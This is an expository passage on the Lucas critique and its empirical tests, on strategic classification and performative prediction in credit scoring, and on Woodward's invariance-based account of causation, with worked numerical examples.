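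The test follows from the second condition. An economist first looks for a break in the process driving $x$, such as the fall in $\lambda$, and then checks whether the equation for $y$ given $x$ broke in the same year. If policy changed and the equation did not, the problem the critique describes did not visibly occur in that instance. If both changed together, the result fits the critique but does not prove it, since something else might have disturbed the equation that year.

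In 1992 Carlo Favero and Hendry applied this strategy to the demand for money in the United States and concluded that the critique did not apply to their model. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons surveyed the articles that cite Lucas's paper and found almost none with evidence that the critique mattered in practice. This was partly because few tests had been done. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, cite the same survey as evidence that careful formal tests of the critique's practical importance were hard to find.

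Estrella and Fuhrer ran their own tests on American data from 1966 to 1997, using a *backward-looking* model, in which inflation and output depend only on past values of inflation, output and interest rates. Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979 and changed how it operated, so the critique suggests there should be a break around then. When Estrella and Fuhrer compared the years up to the third quarter of 1979 with the years after it, they found differences no larger than would arise by chance about 35% of the time. The model looked less stable when they let the break fall at any date. The largest shift in its inflation and output equations was then in 1983, and a shift at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

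### Why real policy changes might do little

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain why backward-looking equations seemed to hold even when the Federal Reserve changed its policy rule. He built an artificial economy in which people look ahead, so the Lucas critique was true by construction. Each simulated history ran for 120 quarters under one policy rule and 120 under another. The rules were based on published estimates for the 1960s and 1970s and for the following decades. He then fitted a backward-looking model to each history and applied the Chow test, a standard test of whether coefficients differ between two periods.

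The Chow test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Across the three forward-looking versions of Rudebusch's model economy and three pairs of rules, it detected the real change at a median rate of 6% and a highest rate of about 16%. Rudebusch also found that the average coefficients barely moved, which matters because the low detection rates alone might show only that the test is nearly useless here. The sum of the coefficients on past inflation, a measure of how long inflation persists, varied by no more than 0.18 across six policy rules in any version of the economy. The responses of output and inflation to a sudden shock were also similar.

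Much of the explanation is that spending responded only weakly to interest rates in Rudebusch's estimates. A new rule for setting interest rates cannot change people's behaviour much if rates have little effect on it. When he made spending more sensitive to interest rates, the critique became more important.

Rudebusch's economy bears on the claim that only invariant relationships can safely be targeted. Its backward-looking equations are not invariant, but a central bank that relied on them would rarely make large errors, provided its new rule differed from the old one by no more than past American rules have differed from one another.

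### What the tests could have missed

Jesper Lindé reached the opposite conclusion in 2001, also with simulated data. He found significant shifts in estimated equations after a policy change, and showed that the super exogeneity test performs badly in samples as short as economists usually have. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's artificial economy reproduced actual business cycles poorly, that Lindé modeled monetary policy as control of the money supply, and that the equations he tested were too simple to be of current interest. These objections apply to Lindé's estimates of the size of the shifts, but not obviously to his warning about short samples.

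Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found another weakness in the standard tests. The tests assume that an equation's errors are about as large after the policy change as before it, but a change of policy can change their size. In their simulation, the central bank at first responds weakly to inflation, raising interest rates by well under one point for each extra point of inflation, and later responds strongly. The weak response allows expectations to become self-fulfilling, which makes the economy more volatile. After the change, the typical error falls by about half in the output equation and by more than half in the inflation equation.

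They generated 20,000 histories, each with 82 quarters before the change and 61 after it, roughly the data available for the United States. The table shows how often each test detected the break they had introduced.

| Equation | Standard test | Test allowing for changing errors | The same, with 150 quarters on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% | 12% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% | 78% |
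| Interest rate (the policy itself) | 91% | 94% | 99% |

With samples of realistic length, an economist using the standard test would nearly always detect the change in policy but wrongly conclude that the rest of the economy had not changed. The super exogeneity test did no better, with detection rates of 2% for output and 9% for inflation before the correction. A test that misses a real break more than nine times in ten provides little evidence that there was none. This weakens the earlier studies that relied on such tests, though not Rudebusch's comparison of the coefficients themselves. Even the corrected test mostly missed the change in the output equation, and longer samples did not help, which suggests that the change was small.

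The standard test detected no break in output or inflation in actual American data from 1960 to 2005. The corrected test detected breaks in both, and in the policy rule. Lubik and Surico date the break in the policy rule to 1980, in inflation to 1981 and in output to 1983. This is the order we would expect from the critique, but three dates are weak evidence, and other things were changing in those years.

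The two simulations differ in the size of the policy change. Rudebusch's method required an economy that the central bank could keep stable, so where the estimated early rules responded too weakly to inflation, he raised the interest-rate response to 1.1 points per point of inflation. Lubik and Surico raised it from 0.4 to 1.5, which takes the economy from self-fulfilling expectations to stability. When they instead raised it from 1.5 to 2.5, which kept the economy stable, their corrected test detected the change in the inflation equation only 23% of the time. So the critique seems to matter most when a reform moves the economy from one of these states to the other, and much less when the central bank adjusts a rule that already works.

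Karimova, Simsek and Orhan (2020), in *Policy implications of the Lucas Critique empirically tested*, later tested the critique with American data on money demand from 1990 to 2015, using the Federal Reserve's change of policy around the global financial crisis. They rejected super exogeneity and took this as support for the critique. But the crisis also frightened people into holding safe assets and damaged the banks, and either effect could have altered the demand for money even if the Federal Reserve had kept its old rule.

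### Are deep parameters any deeper?

Lucas's critique led many economists to rebuild their models around quantities like $b$, which describe people's tastes and the available technology. They called these *deep* parameters and expected them to survive a change of policy. But $b$ was invariant in the example only by assumption. Suppose half of the hiring comes from firms with a $b$ of 3 and half from firms with a $b$ of 1, so the average is 2. If shorter-lived subsidies drive many of the more responsive firms out of business, so that they account for only a quarter of hiring, the average falls to 1.5. The slope after the reform is then 0.3 instead of 0.4, even though no firm's $b$ has changed.

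In 2013, Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide simulated an economy of varied households under different tax policies, then fitted the usual kind of model, which has a single representative household, to the results. That household's supposedly deep parameters, the ones that policy should not affect, changed with the tax policy.

Price-setting raises a similar doubt. Many models, including the one Lubik and Surico used, assume that each firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its price in any period. Nobody expects this chance to stay the same if inflation goes from 2% to 50%. In 2007 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez let such parameters drift over time in a model of the United States, and found that the ones governing price changes moved with inflation.

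In Estrella and Fuhrer's tests, models built on deep parameters did worse than the backward-looking one. For a simple forward-looking model, the probability of seeing such large differences before and after 1979 by chance was about one in a hundred trillion. But that model described the economy poorly even in the period used to estimate it, when its predictions of inflation tended to rise as inflation fell. The rejection also came entirely from the intercepts. A more flexible version fitted better, and the evidence against it was weaker. The probability was 0.15% by the usual formula, but 11% when Estrella and Fuhrer allowed for the length of the sample.

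These results show that deriving a coefficient from a theory of rational choice does not make it invariant, because the theory may misdescribe what people want, what constrains them or how they form expectations. They do not show that the idea of deep parameters is mistaken. Haavelmo had already warned that any relation might depend on more basic ones. Estrella and Fuhrer conclude that economists need to test every model for stability before using it for policy, but they acknowledge that a model that stayed stable through past changes may still fail under a new one.

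### Predicting a new rule from old surprises

Economists don't always need to find deep parameters. *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, evidence gathered under one rule is enough to predict the effects of another. Economists need evidence of how people responded to *policy shocks*, which occur when the authorities surprise people by departing from their usual rule.

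In the apprentice subsidy example, the economist observes two sorts of surprise while $\lambda$ is still 0.9. In the first, the subsidy rises by 1 this year, so firms expect it to be 0.9 above average next year and hire 1.8 extra apprentices. In the second, the government leaves this year's subsidy alone but announces that next year's will be 1 higher than the rule implies, and firms hire 2 extra apprentices.

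Under the new rule, a subsidy of 1 this year should lead firms to expect 0.2 next year. The economist can produce the same expectation under the old rule by combining a surprise rise of 1 today with an announced cut of 0.7 for next year. The predicted hiring is

$$1.8 - 0.7 \times 2 = 0.4,$$

which is the right answer. The economist did not need to know that firms forecast the subsidy, or what $b$ was.

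An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, enforces a new rule by adding a new surprise in each period, which leaves people with the wrong expectations. The subsidy would follow the right path, 1 this year and 0.2 the next, but firms would expect 0.9 until the cut arrived and would hire 1.8 in the meantime. McKay and Wolf put all the surprises at the start, so people expect the new rule to hold and also see it hold.

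Their result depends on two assumptions. The first is that policy affects people only through the path they expect the policy variable to take. Firms that expect 0.2 must behave the same way whether that expectation comes from a rule or a one-off announcement. Many standard models have this property. The assumption fails when people use policy to work out something they cannot observe, because the rule then affects how much they can learn. Lucas's sellers are in roughly that position, since how they read a price rise depends on how erratic demand policy has been. The second assumption is that the economy is linear, so a shock twice as large has twice the effect, whatever the state of the economy. McKay and Wolf accept that this makes their method better suited to comparing ways of smoothing the business cycle than to studying a new inflation target. The method is therefore not well suited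 to studying a permanent rise in inflation, the policy Lucas warned about in his third case.

In the example, one announcement was enough because only next year's subsidy mattered. In general, people care about many future years, and the economist needs a different surprise for each one, but real data offer only a few. McKay and Wolf use two well-known series of American monetary shocks, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects, and find the combination that comes closest to the new rule. For an economy hit by a fall in the productivity of investment, they could closely imitate several rules, including one that targets total spending, but not one that fixes the interest rate.

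Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, call the theory elegant but doubt that economists can apply it. Once the model includes announcements about the future, it has more kinds of shock than observed variables, and they argue that economists then cannot recover the response to each shock from the data. In the example, an economist who saw only the subsidy and hiring might be able to recover the responses to two kinds of shock, but not if firms also hired for reasons of their own. The method then depends on outside evidence of which shock was which.

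Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, concede that the available shocks mostly concern short-lived changes in interest rates. They estimate the effects of those changes from data and use a theoretical model only to extend the results to longer-lasting changes. The model made little difference to their answers to two of their three questions: whether monetary policy could have made the post-war economy less volatile, and how the recession after 2008 would have gone if interest rates could have fallen well below zero.

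The remaining question was what the Federal Reserve could have done about inflation after the summer of 2021, and the answer depended heavily on the model. Inflation looked likely to last, so interest rates far in the future mattered. If firms look that far ahead when they set prices, the central bank could have lowered inflation at once by guiding expectations of future rates, with little loss of output in the short run. If firms largely ignore the distant future, the same guidance would have had almost no effect. Models with either sort of firm fit the evidence on short-lived changes equally well, so that evidence can't be used to choose between them.

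## What happens when people respond to the score that judges them?

Lucas's argument applies to anyone who estimates a rule from old data and then announces it. A lender, for example, can learn from past customers which habits go with repaying a loan and base a credit score on them. Once applicants know what raises the score, they have a reason to change their habits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. Machine-learning researchers call the study of such responses *strategic classification*.

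If a credit score depends on savings, borrowers can raise it by keeping a cousin's money in their account for a week, which doesn't make them any safer to lend to, or by building up savings of their own, which let them keep paying the instalments after losing a job. Early work on strategic classification mostly assumed that every response was of the first kind, so it aimed to design scores that people could not fool.

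### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference causally. They compare the average outcome after people have responded to a rule $f$ with the average outcome before:

$$I(f) = E[Y \text{ after the response to } f] - E[Y].$$

If $I(f)$ is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Because $I(f)$ is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if most people cheat and only a few actually save.

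A rule can use features that don't affect the outcome without encouraging gaming, as Miller and colleagues show with a small model. In a credit version of that model, savings affect how reliably a person repays, and reliability affects their record of paying phone bills on time. This is the same chain as teaching hours, understanding and test scores. The lender scores people on the bill record alone, which has no effect on reliability.

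What happens next depends on what it costs people to change. Suppose that raising savings by $s$ and the bill record by $r$ costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}sr + \tfrac{5}{8}r^2,$$

where the negative middle term means that people with savings find it easier to pay bills on time. (The numbers are invented.) If each point on the record is worth 1 to an applicant, the best response is to raise the record by 1 and savings by 0.5, so reliability goes up by 0.5. Now suppose that paying bills promptly leaves people with less to save, so the middle term is positive. The best response is then to raise the record by 1 and run savings down by 0.5, and reliability falls by 0.5. The scoring rule and the causal relations are the same in both cases.

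### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues then prove that anyone with a general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could use it to discover which way causes run. Suppose a researcher knows which variables are directly linked but not the direction of each link. For example, savings might make people reliable, or reliable people might simply save more. The researcher can proceed as follows:

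1. Take one linked pair, such as savings and reliability, and treat reliability as the outcome to improve.
2. Describe to the method a population that can change its savings for free but finds changing anything else prohibitively expensive.
3. Ask for a rule that would raise average reliability in that population.
4. If savings affect reliability, such a rule exists, and the method will return one. If reliability affects savings, nothing people do to their savings can change their reliability, so the method has to report failure.

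Doing this once for each link gives all the directions. Observational data alone generally can't settle them, so a method that always worked would need causal knowledge from somewhere else. The proof assumes that every cause can be changed in some way that raises the average effect. That fails if, say, savings help half of people and hurt the other half equally.

Miller and colleagues point out that this isn't a hardness result in the usual sense, since researchers can often learn causal directions by experiment. The theorem also concerns a method that works for any outcome and any pattern of costs, so a lender designing a single score might still find a good rule by luck.

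### Each published rule as an experiment

A lender who changes the score and observes how people respond is running an experiment. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) turns this into a procedure. The decision-maker first publishes a rule that rewards nothing and records the average outcome. It then rewards one visible feature at a time, each time with a new group of people, and records how much the average outcome changes. The final rule weights each feature in proportion to that change. With $d$ visible features, this takes $d + 1$ rounds, and the decision-maker doesn't need to know anything about hidden features or what people are able to change.

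They illustrate this with a car insurer who can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or hold a motorcycle licence, but not how carefully they drive. People who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle teaches people useful things about the road but also makes them more reckless. Their numbers imply the following effects, with higher values meaning fewer accidents.

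| Feature | Effect of the feature itself | Effect of rewarding it |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a car | 0 | +2 |
| Drives a minivan | 0 | 0 |
| Has a motorcycle licence | +1 | −1 |

The licence is the only visible feature that makes driving safer, but rewarding it leads to more accidents. The rule that prevents the most accidents rewards car ownership and penalises the licence. Minivan ownership is useful for prediction at first, because careful parents tend to drive minivans, but buying one doesn't make anyone more careful. An insurer that wants accurate prices may therefore need a different rule from one that wants safer customers, and a researcher who wants the true effects may need a third. Anyone who wants to change the outcome does so through the reward, and rewarding a feature can have the opposite effect to the feature itself.

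The insurer sets worse prices while it experiments, and it has to wait for accidents before each comparison. The theory assumes that outcomes are linear in the features and that people respond to a given reward the same way every time.

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) uses successive scoring rules to estimate how the features themselves affect the outcome. With one feature, the estimate is the change in the outcome divided by the change in the feature when the rule changes. This requires that the rule affect the outcome only through the feature. Lending can easily violate that condition, because a worse score may bring a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay.

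### Stable rules and optimal rules

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of feedback in general. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes what it predicts. Let $\theta$ stand for the rule, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data when the rule is in use, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the loss from applying the rule to a case $Z$. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the rule itself brings about:

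$$PR(\theta) = E_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

An *optimal* rule makes this as small as possible. A *stable* rule is the best one for the data it produces,

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta E_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

so a lender who retrains the model on those data gets the same rule back. The search for a stable rule takes the data as given, while the search for an optimal rule also counts how the data would change.

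Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example can be restated in terms of credit. A lender has equal numbers of risky and safe customers. If everyone pays the same interest rate, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group default. The lender then sets interest rates by predicted risk. Each percentage point that a group's prediction is above 50% raises its actual default rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by 0.2 points. Predictions of 70% and 30% therefore lead to default rates of 74% and 26%. After the lender retrains the model on those results, the default rates become 74.8% and 25.2%, and with further retraining they settle at 75% and 25%.

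That rule is stable, but the optimal rule has a lower mean squared error, 0.183 rather than 0.188. It predicts default rates of 83% and 17% for the two groups, while the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its error is still lower because harsher terms push more of the risky group into default, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. A lender who wanted fewer risky customers to default would choose neither rule.

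Whether retraining settles down at all depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the rule changes by one unit, where distance is the average amount one has to move the records to turn one dataset into the other. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the rule or the data change. The curvature $\gamma$ is a minimum on how sharply the loss bends around the best rule. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between successive rules by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges to a single stable rule if

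$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

If people respond more strongly than this, retraining may cycle without settling. A lender might treat some habit as a good sign until everyone fakes it, then ignore it until people stop faking it and it becomes informative again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any one of the conditions fails.

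But retraining can still converge without the guarantee. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real credit records to simulate people changing three features, such as the number of open credit lines, in response to their scores. A gradual form of retraining converged when responses were weak, although none of the settings they tried met the condition that guarantees convergence for that method. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that retraining on the last two rounds of data, instead of only the last one, extends the guarantee to more cases.

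A rule that has stopped changing can still be a terrible choice. Suppose a lender offers free budgeting advice and chooses an amount $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The advice costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and saves $z\theta$ in defaults, where $z$ measures how many borrowers are willing to use it. Borrowers get used to the advice as the lender offers more of it, so $z = 0.75\,\theta$. If the lender chooses the best amount each year for last year's $z$, it sets $\theta$ equal to that $z$. Starting from 1, the service shrinks to 0.75, then to 0.56, and on toward zero. Zero is the only stable choice, and it brings no gain, while the full service would have brought a gain of 0.25 a year.

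*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between half of $\gamma/\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, where retraining is certain to converge. The unique stable rule can then be the worst one available. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal rules lie within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the budgeting example this bound is 1.5, which is more than the whole range of choices, so it rules nothing out. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops inference methods for the stable rule, which would help the lender estimate more exactly where retraining ends up but not whether that outcome is good.

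### When faking has a price

Charles Goodhart returned to the subject in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models people who fake their data. In the model, a statistician estimates a rule from honest historical data and publishes it. Future applicants can then shift each reported feature by $a$ at a cost of $\tfrac{c}{2}a^2$, without changing the true feature or the outcome. If the rule has a slope of $b$ on the feature, the best shift is $a = b/c$, which raises the prediction by $b^2/c$ and costs the applicant half that much. With $b = 2$ and $c = 4$, everyone shifts by 0.5 and gets a prediction that is 1 too high.

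*Penalised regression* holds slopes down so that the model does not fit the noise in its data, and a stronger penalty also gives some protection against faking. Ridge regression limits the sum of the squared slopes to some number $t$. When the limit binds and every feature has the same $c$, predictions are too high by exactly $t/c$. Lasso limits the sum of the slopes' absolute values, and if costs rise extremely steeply with the size of the shift, the error is proportional to that limit instead. Halving every slope cuts the error to a quarter in the first case and to a half in the second.

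The statistician can do better by correcting for the faking directly. If everyone shifts by the same amount, the statistician only needs to lower the intercept by $t/c$ and can leave the slopes alone. If the cost depends on the shift as a percentage of the true value, people with higher values shift further, and the statistician has to lower the slopes. For example, with an honest slope of 1.5 and $c = 2$, the corrected slope is 1. Applicants then inflate the feature by half, and a slope of 1 on the inflated value gives the same prediction as a slope of 1.5 on the true value.

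The corrected predictions are as accurate as if nobody had faked anything, but applicants don't repay any more often. They still bear the cost of faking, because the lower intercept penalises anyone who stays honest. A statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores these costs and chooses a weaker penalty than a planner who counts them would. Averaging several models reduces the costs. If two equally demanding models use entirely different features, averaging them cuts the cost of faking in half.

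The correction relies on $c$ much as Lucas's followers relied on deep parameters. The slopes or the intercept may change, but the cost of faking has to stay fixed, be the same for everyone, and be known to the statistician. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a population in which some people could fake ten times as easily as others, and chose the numbers to show how badly standard methods can fail. They instead work out how people would respond to each candidate rule and choose the one that fits best after the response.

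| Rule | Squared error if nobody responds | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on honest data | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Chosen in anticipation of the response | 9.2 | 1.94 |

The retrained rules here used data from all earlier rounds. When Björkegren and colleagues used only the latest round, retraining never settled. Anticipation also depended on knowing the costs. When they deliberately assumed the wrong costs, the error was 10.8, over five times the best figure but still far lower than with least squares.

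Faking doesn't always hurt the lender, because it carries information if good borrowers find it easier to raise a feature than bad ones do. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) describes rules that push unqualified applicants to improve while leaving qualified applicants with poor records some room to manipulate, since the firm gains by accepting them. This result is theoretical, without field data.

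### What people do in practice

Good evidence shows that people respond to rules that judge them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to seem poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned the rule that decided who qualified for social programmes, the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

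Their own field experiment, with 1,557 people in Kenya, measured how people responded and how those responses affected predictions. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as digital lenders' apps do. In some weeks the researchers paid randomly chosen people to change one behaviour, such as making more calls, to find out how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming. In other weeks the researchers offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners, and varied how much they revealed about the rule the app used.

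Revealing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard methods by 23% on average. For rules designed to account for the measured costs, the loss was about 8%. So a relationship that people can disturb may still be usable if someone has measured how far they will disturb it. However, the costs were measured with the same population, app and kind of reward as the test, and people might try harder if a lender offered much larger sums.

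The experiment also gave people no way to really improve, since sending more texts for a week doesn't make anyone a high earner. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that this matters for whether institutions should keep their rules secret. Disclosing the rules seriously increases harmful gaming only if four conditions hold. The first is that the measured features are poor enough proxies to leave "wiggle room". A lender who scored people on savings they had kept up for two years would leave much less wiggle room than one who scored them on last week's balance.

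## Is invariance what makes a relationship causal?

Economists looked for relationships that survive intervention because they wanted to give reliable advice. The philosopher James Woodward went further and used this property to say what causation is. In his *Making Things Happen* (2003), X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. A generalisation relating X to Y is causal, and can explain Y, if it would still hold under at least some interventions on X. The link between barometer readings and storms fails this test because it would break if someone set the reading by hand.

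Peter Menzies and Huw Price had proposed a similar account in 1993, in which A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Woodward objects that a freely chosen act can still produce a misleading correlation. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer's needle to match it, the needle's position will still correlate with storms, although neither affects the other. The definition of an intervention therefore has to specify how the change comes about rather than who makes it.

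### Four conditions on an intervention

In Woodward's account, an intervention on X is always an intervention *with respect to* some Y, the variable it might affect. Suppose an official wants to know whether teaching hours (X) affect understanding (Y). Woodward restates the conditions from his 2003 work in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the school shows the reason for each:

1. The intervention is the only cause of X. If keen schools went on choosing their own hours, the effects of keenness would look like effects of hours.
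2. The intervention does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Pupils who hear that they are in a special programme may work harder, just as patients may recover because they expect a pill to help.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X causes the intervention. The official must not give the extra hours to schools where ambitious parents asked for them.
4. The intervention leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from the intervention through X to Y. If new textbooks arrive along with the extra hours, nobody can tell which of them helped.

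A lottery that assigns hours to schools comes close to meeting all four. A process with no human involvement can also meet them, and scientists call this a natural experiment.

The first condition is stricter than many experiments need. In 2007 Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines studied soft interventions, such as giving randomly chosen people extra money on top of their earnings. The recipients' incomes still depend on their jobs, but the extra money is unrelated to anything else about them, so researchers can learn from its effects.

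One variable can affect another in two ways that cancel out. Suppose an extra hour of teaching raises pupils' understanding by one point but also makes them lose sleep, which lowers it by one point. No intervention on hours alone will change understanding, so hours are not what Woodward calls a *total* cause of it. They are still a *direct* cause, because extra hours would raise understanding if a separate intervention kept sleep fixed. The official needs to know the total effect, unless the school can also protect the pupils' sleep.

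### A rule for one kind of spring

A stretched spring pulls back with a force proportional to its extension:

$$F = kx.$$

Let $k$ be 50 newtons per metre. Stretching the spring by 0.1 metres produces a pull of 5 newtons, and stretching it by 0.2 metres produces 10. Beyond some point, say 0.3 metres, the metal deforms and the formula no longer holds. (The numbers are invented.)

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that the formula for the spring explains the spring's behaviour even though it is not a universal law. To explain an outcome, in his view, is to show how it would have been different if its causes had been different. The formula does this within its range, and would do so even if the universe contained only one such spring. Many philosophers thought that only universal laws without exceptions could explain anything. That would exclude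 the formula, since it fails at long extensions and other springs have a different $k$ or follow no such rule.

A relationship can also be limited to one period. Woodward imagines that the Phillips curve held under American government interventions only between 1870 and 1970. In that case, if the government had raised inflation in 1915 and unemployment had then fallen, the curve could have explained the fall.

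Holding without exception isn't enough to make a relationship causal either. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, but a man who stopped taking them still wouldn't become pregnant, so the pills don't explain why he isn't.

### Range and explanatory depth

The formula for the spring holds for some extensions and not for others, and a better formula might hold for more, so invariance comes in degrees. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that a generalisation explains nothing if it survives no intervention on its own variables. They add that, above this threshold, a generalisation generally gives deeper explanations the wider the range of interventions it survives.

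Their main example is Galileo's rule for falling bodies. An object dropped from a height of $h$ metres reaches the ground after $t$ seconds, where $h = 4.9\,t^2$. Newton's laws give

$$h = \frac{GM}{2R^2}\,t^2,$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ and $R$ are the planet's mass and radius. Both formulas say that a fall of 20 metres takes about 2 seconds on Earth. On Mars it takes about 3.3 seconds, which Newton's formula predicts and Galileo's does not. Galileo's rule treats the mass and radius of the Earth as fixed background, whereas Newton's formula includes them as variables and so shows what the 4.9 depends on. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that this may be the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another.

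Covering more kinds of things does not add depth in their sense. A statement that joined Galileo's rule to a law about gases would cover both stones and gases, but it would explain the fall of a stone no better than Galileo's rule does alone.

Whether a relationship holds under intervention also depends on how someone changes a variable. Hitchcock and Woodward consider a formula that predicts a plant's height from the total water and fertiliser it receives. If a gardener pours on the whole season's water on the last day, the plant will not reach the predicted height. A formula with a separate variable for each week's water would hold under more ways of watering.

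A deeper explanation can be less accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that a rough formula fitted to data may predict a plant's height better than a deeper theory of plant growth. *Explanatory Depth* (Weslake, 2010) defends a different measure of depth, by which explanations outside fundamental physics can be deeper than those within it.

An engineer who will stretch the spring by at most 0.2 metres gains little from a deeper theory of how metals deform. But the engineer can't infer that the relation between extension and force will hold at 0.4 metres just because it is causal. To be causal, a relationship only has to hold under some interventions, and these may not include the planned one.

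### Three kinds of stability

Three properties are easy to confuse. *Invariance under intervention* concerns changes to the variables in the relation itself, as when someone stretches the spring. *Background stability* concerns changes in things the relation leaves out, such as the room's temperature. *Independence* concerns changes to other mechanisms in the same system. If the spring is part of a kitchen scale, someone can replace the dial without altering how the spring pulls.

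Stability against background changes is not by itself a sign of causation, because any relation, even an accidental one, survives countless changes that have nothing to do with it. Woodward's example is the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. It would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else or China had had different leaders. But it would have been false if someone had put a penny in the pocket, because the penny would not have turned into a dime.

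A relationship can also be causal by Woodward's definition but hold only under some background conditions. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes Samantha, whose genes give her dark skin in a society that denies education to dark-skinned people, so she never learns to read. Intervening on her genes would change whether she can read, so by that definition the genes are a cause. In a society without that discrimination, the same intervention would make no difference. Hitchcock and Woodward treat this kind of sensitivity as a sign that the relation leaves out a variable. Here the missing variable is discrimination, which is also what a reformer would want to change.

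Independence can be missing when the other two are present. For example, the solved equation for sales in the market with the tax still holds when the tax changes, but not when sellers change how they respond to prices. Woodward treats Haavelmo's autonomy as another name for invariance, but he requires the changes it covers to include interventions on the relation's own variables, which Haavelmo's definition doesn't explicitly require. Whether the mechanisms in real systems are generally independent is a separate dispute.

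In *Causation with a Human Face* (2021), Woodward turned to how people tell better causal relationships from worse ones, and compared psychologists' findings with an account of how people ought to reason. On this approach, relationships that pass the basic test for causation can be more or less useful. People have good reason to value background stability, because it lets them apply what they learned in one place somewhere else. The link between Samantha's genes and her literacy is causal, but it would be a poor guide to any other society.

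### Is the definition circular?

An intervention causes a change in X, and the other three conditions also mention causes. Critics have long complained that theories of this kind explain causation in terms of itself. Woodward concedes that his account cannot reduce causation to non-causal terms, but he denies that it is viciously circular, because none of the four conditions mentions whether X affects Y. The official can therefore use what is already known about lotteries, parents and textbooks to learn something new about teaching hours.

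He thinks Judea Pearl's definition is more vulnerable to the objection. Pearl requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism intact, and this seems to include any mechanism that leads from X to Y, which is the one in question.

Woodward also points out that his account disagrees with other theories, which it could not do if it were empty. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, Woodward counts the failure as a cause of the death, since watering would have saved the plant. Some philosophers think a cause must transmit energy or something similar to its effect. Their theory implies that the failure caused nothing, because no energy passed from the gardener to the plant.

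This reply works for one causal claim at a time. But the evidence for each claim depends on other causal claims, so nobody can use the definition without already having some causal knowledge. An official who doubts whether the lottery itself encouraged some pupils has to settle that before trusting the result about hours. Haavelmo faced much the same difficulty when he said that recognising autonomous relations takes factual knowledge.

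### Causes that nobody can change

The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physically possible intervention on it. Anything massive enough to move the moon would also pull on the sea, which violates the second condition. Woodward replies that the causal claim needs only a well-grounded theory from which we can work out what would happen if the moon's pull alone were different, and Newton's theory meets that requirement.

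No theory can help when the change itself makes no sense. Nobody has a coherent idea of what turning a raven into a lizard would involve, so it is unclear what "being a raven causes blackness" means. A claim about the genes that control the bird's pigment would be clearer. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin have raised similar doubts about treating race or gender as a cause.

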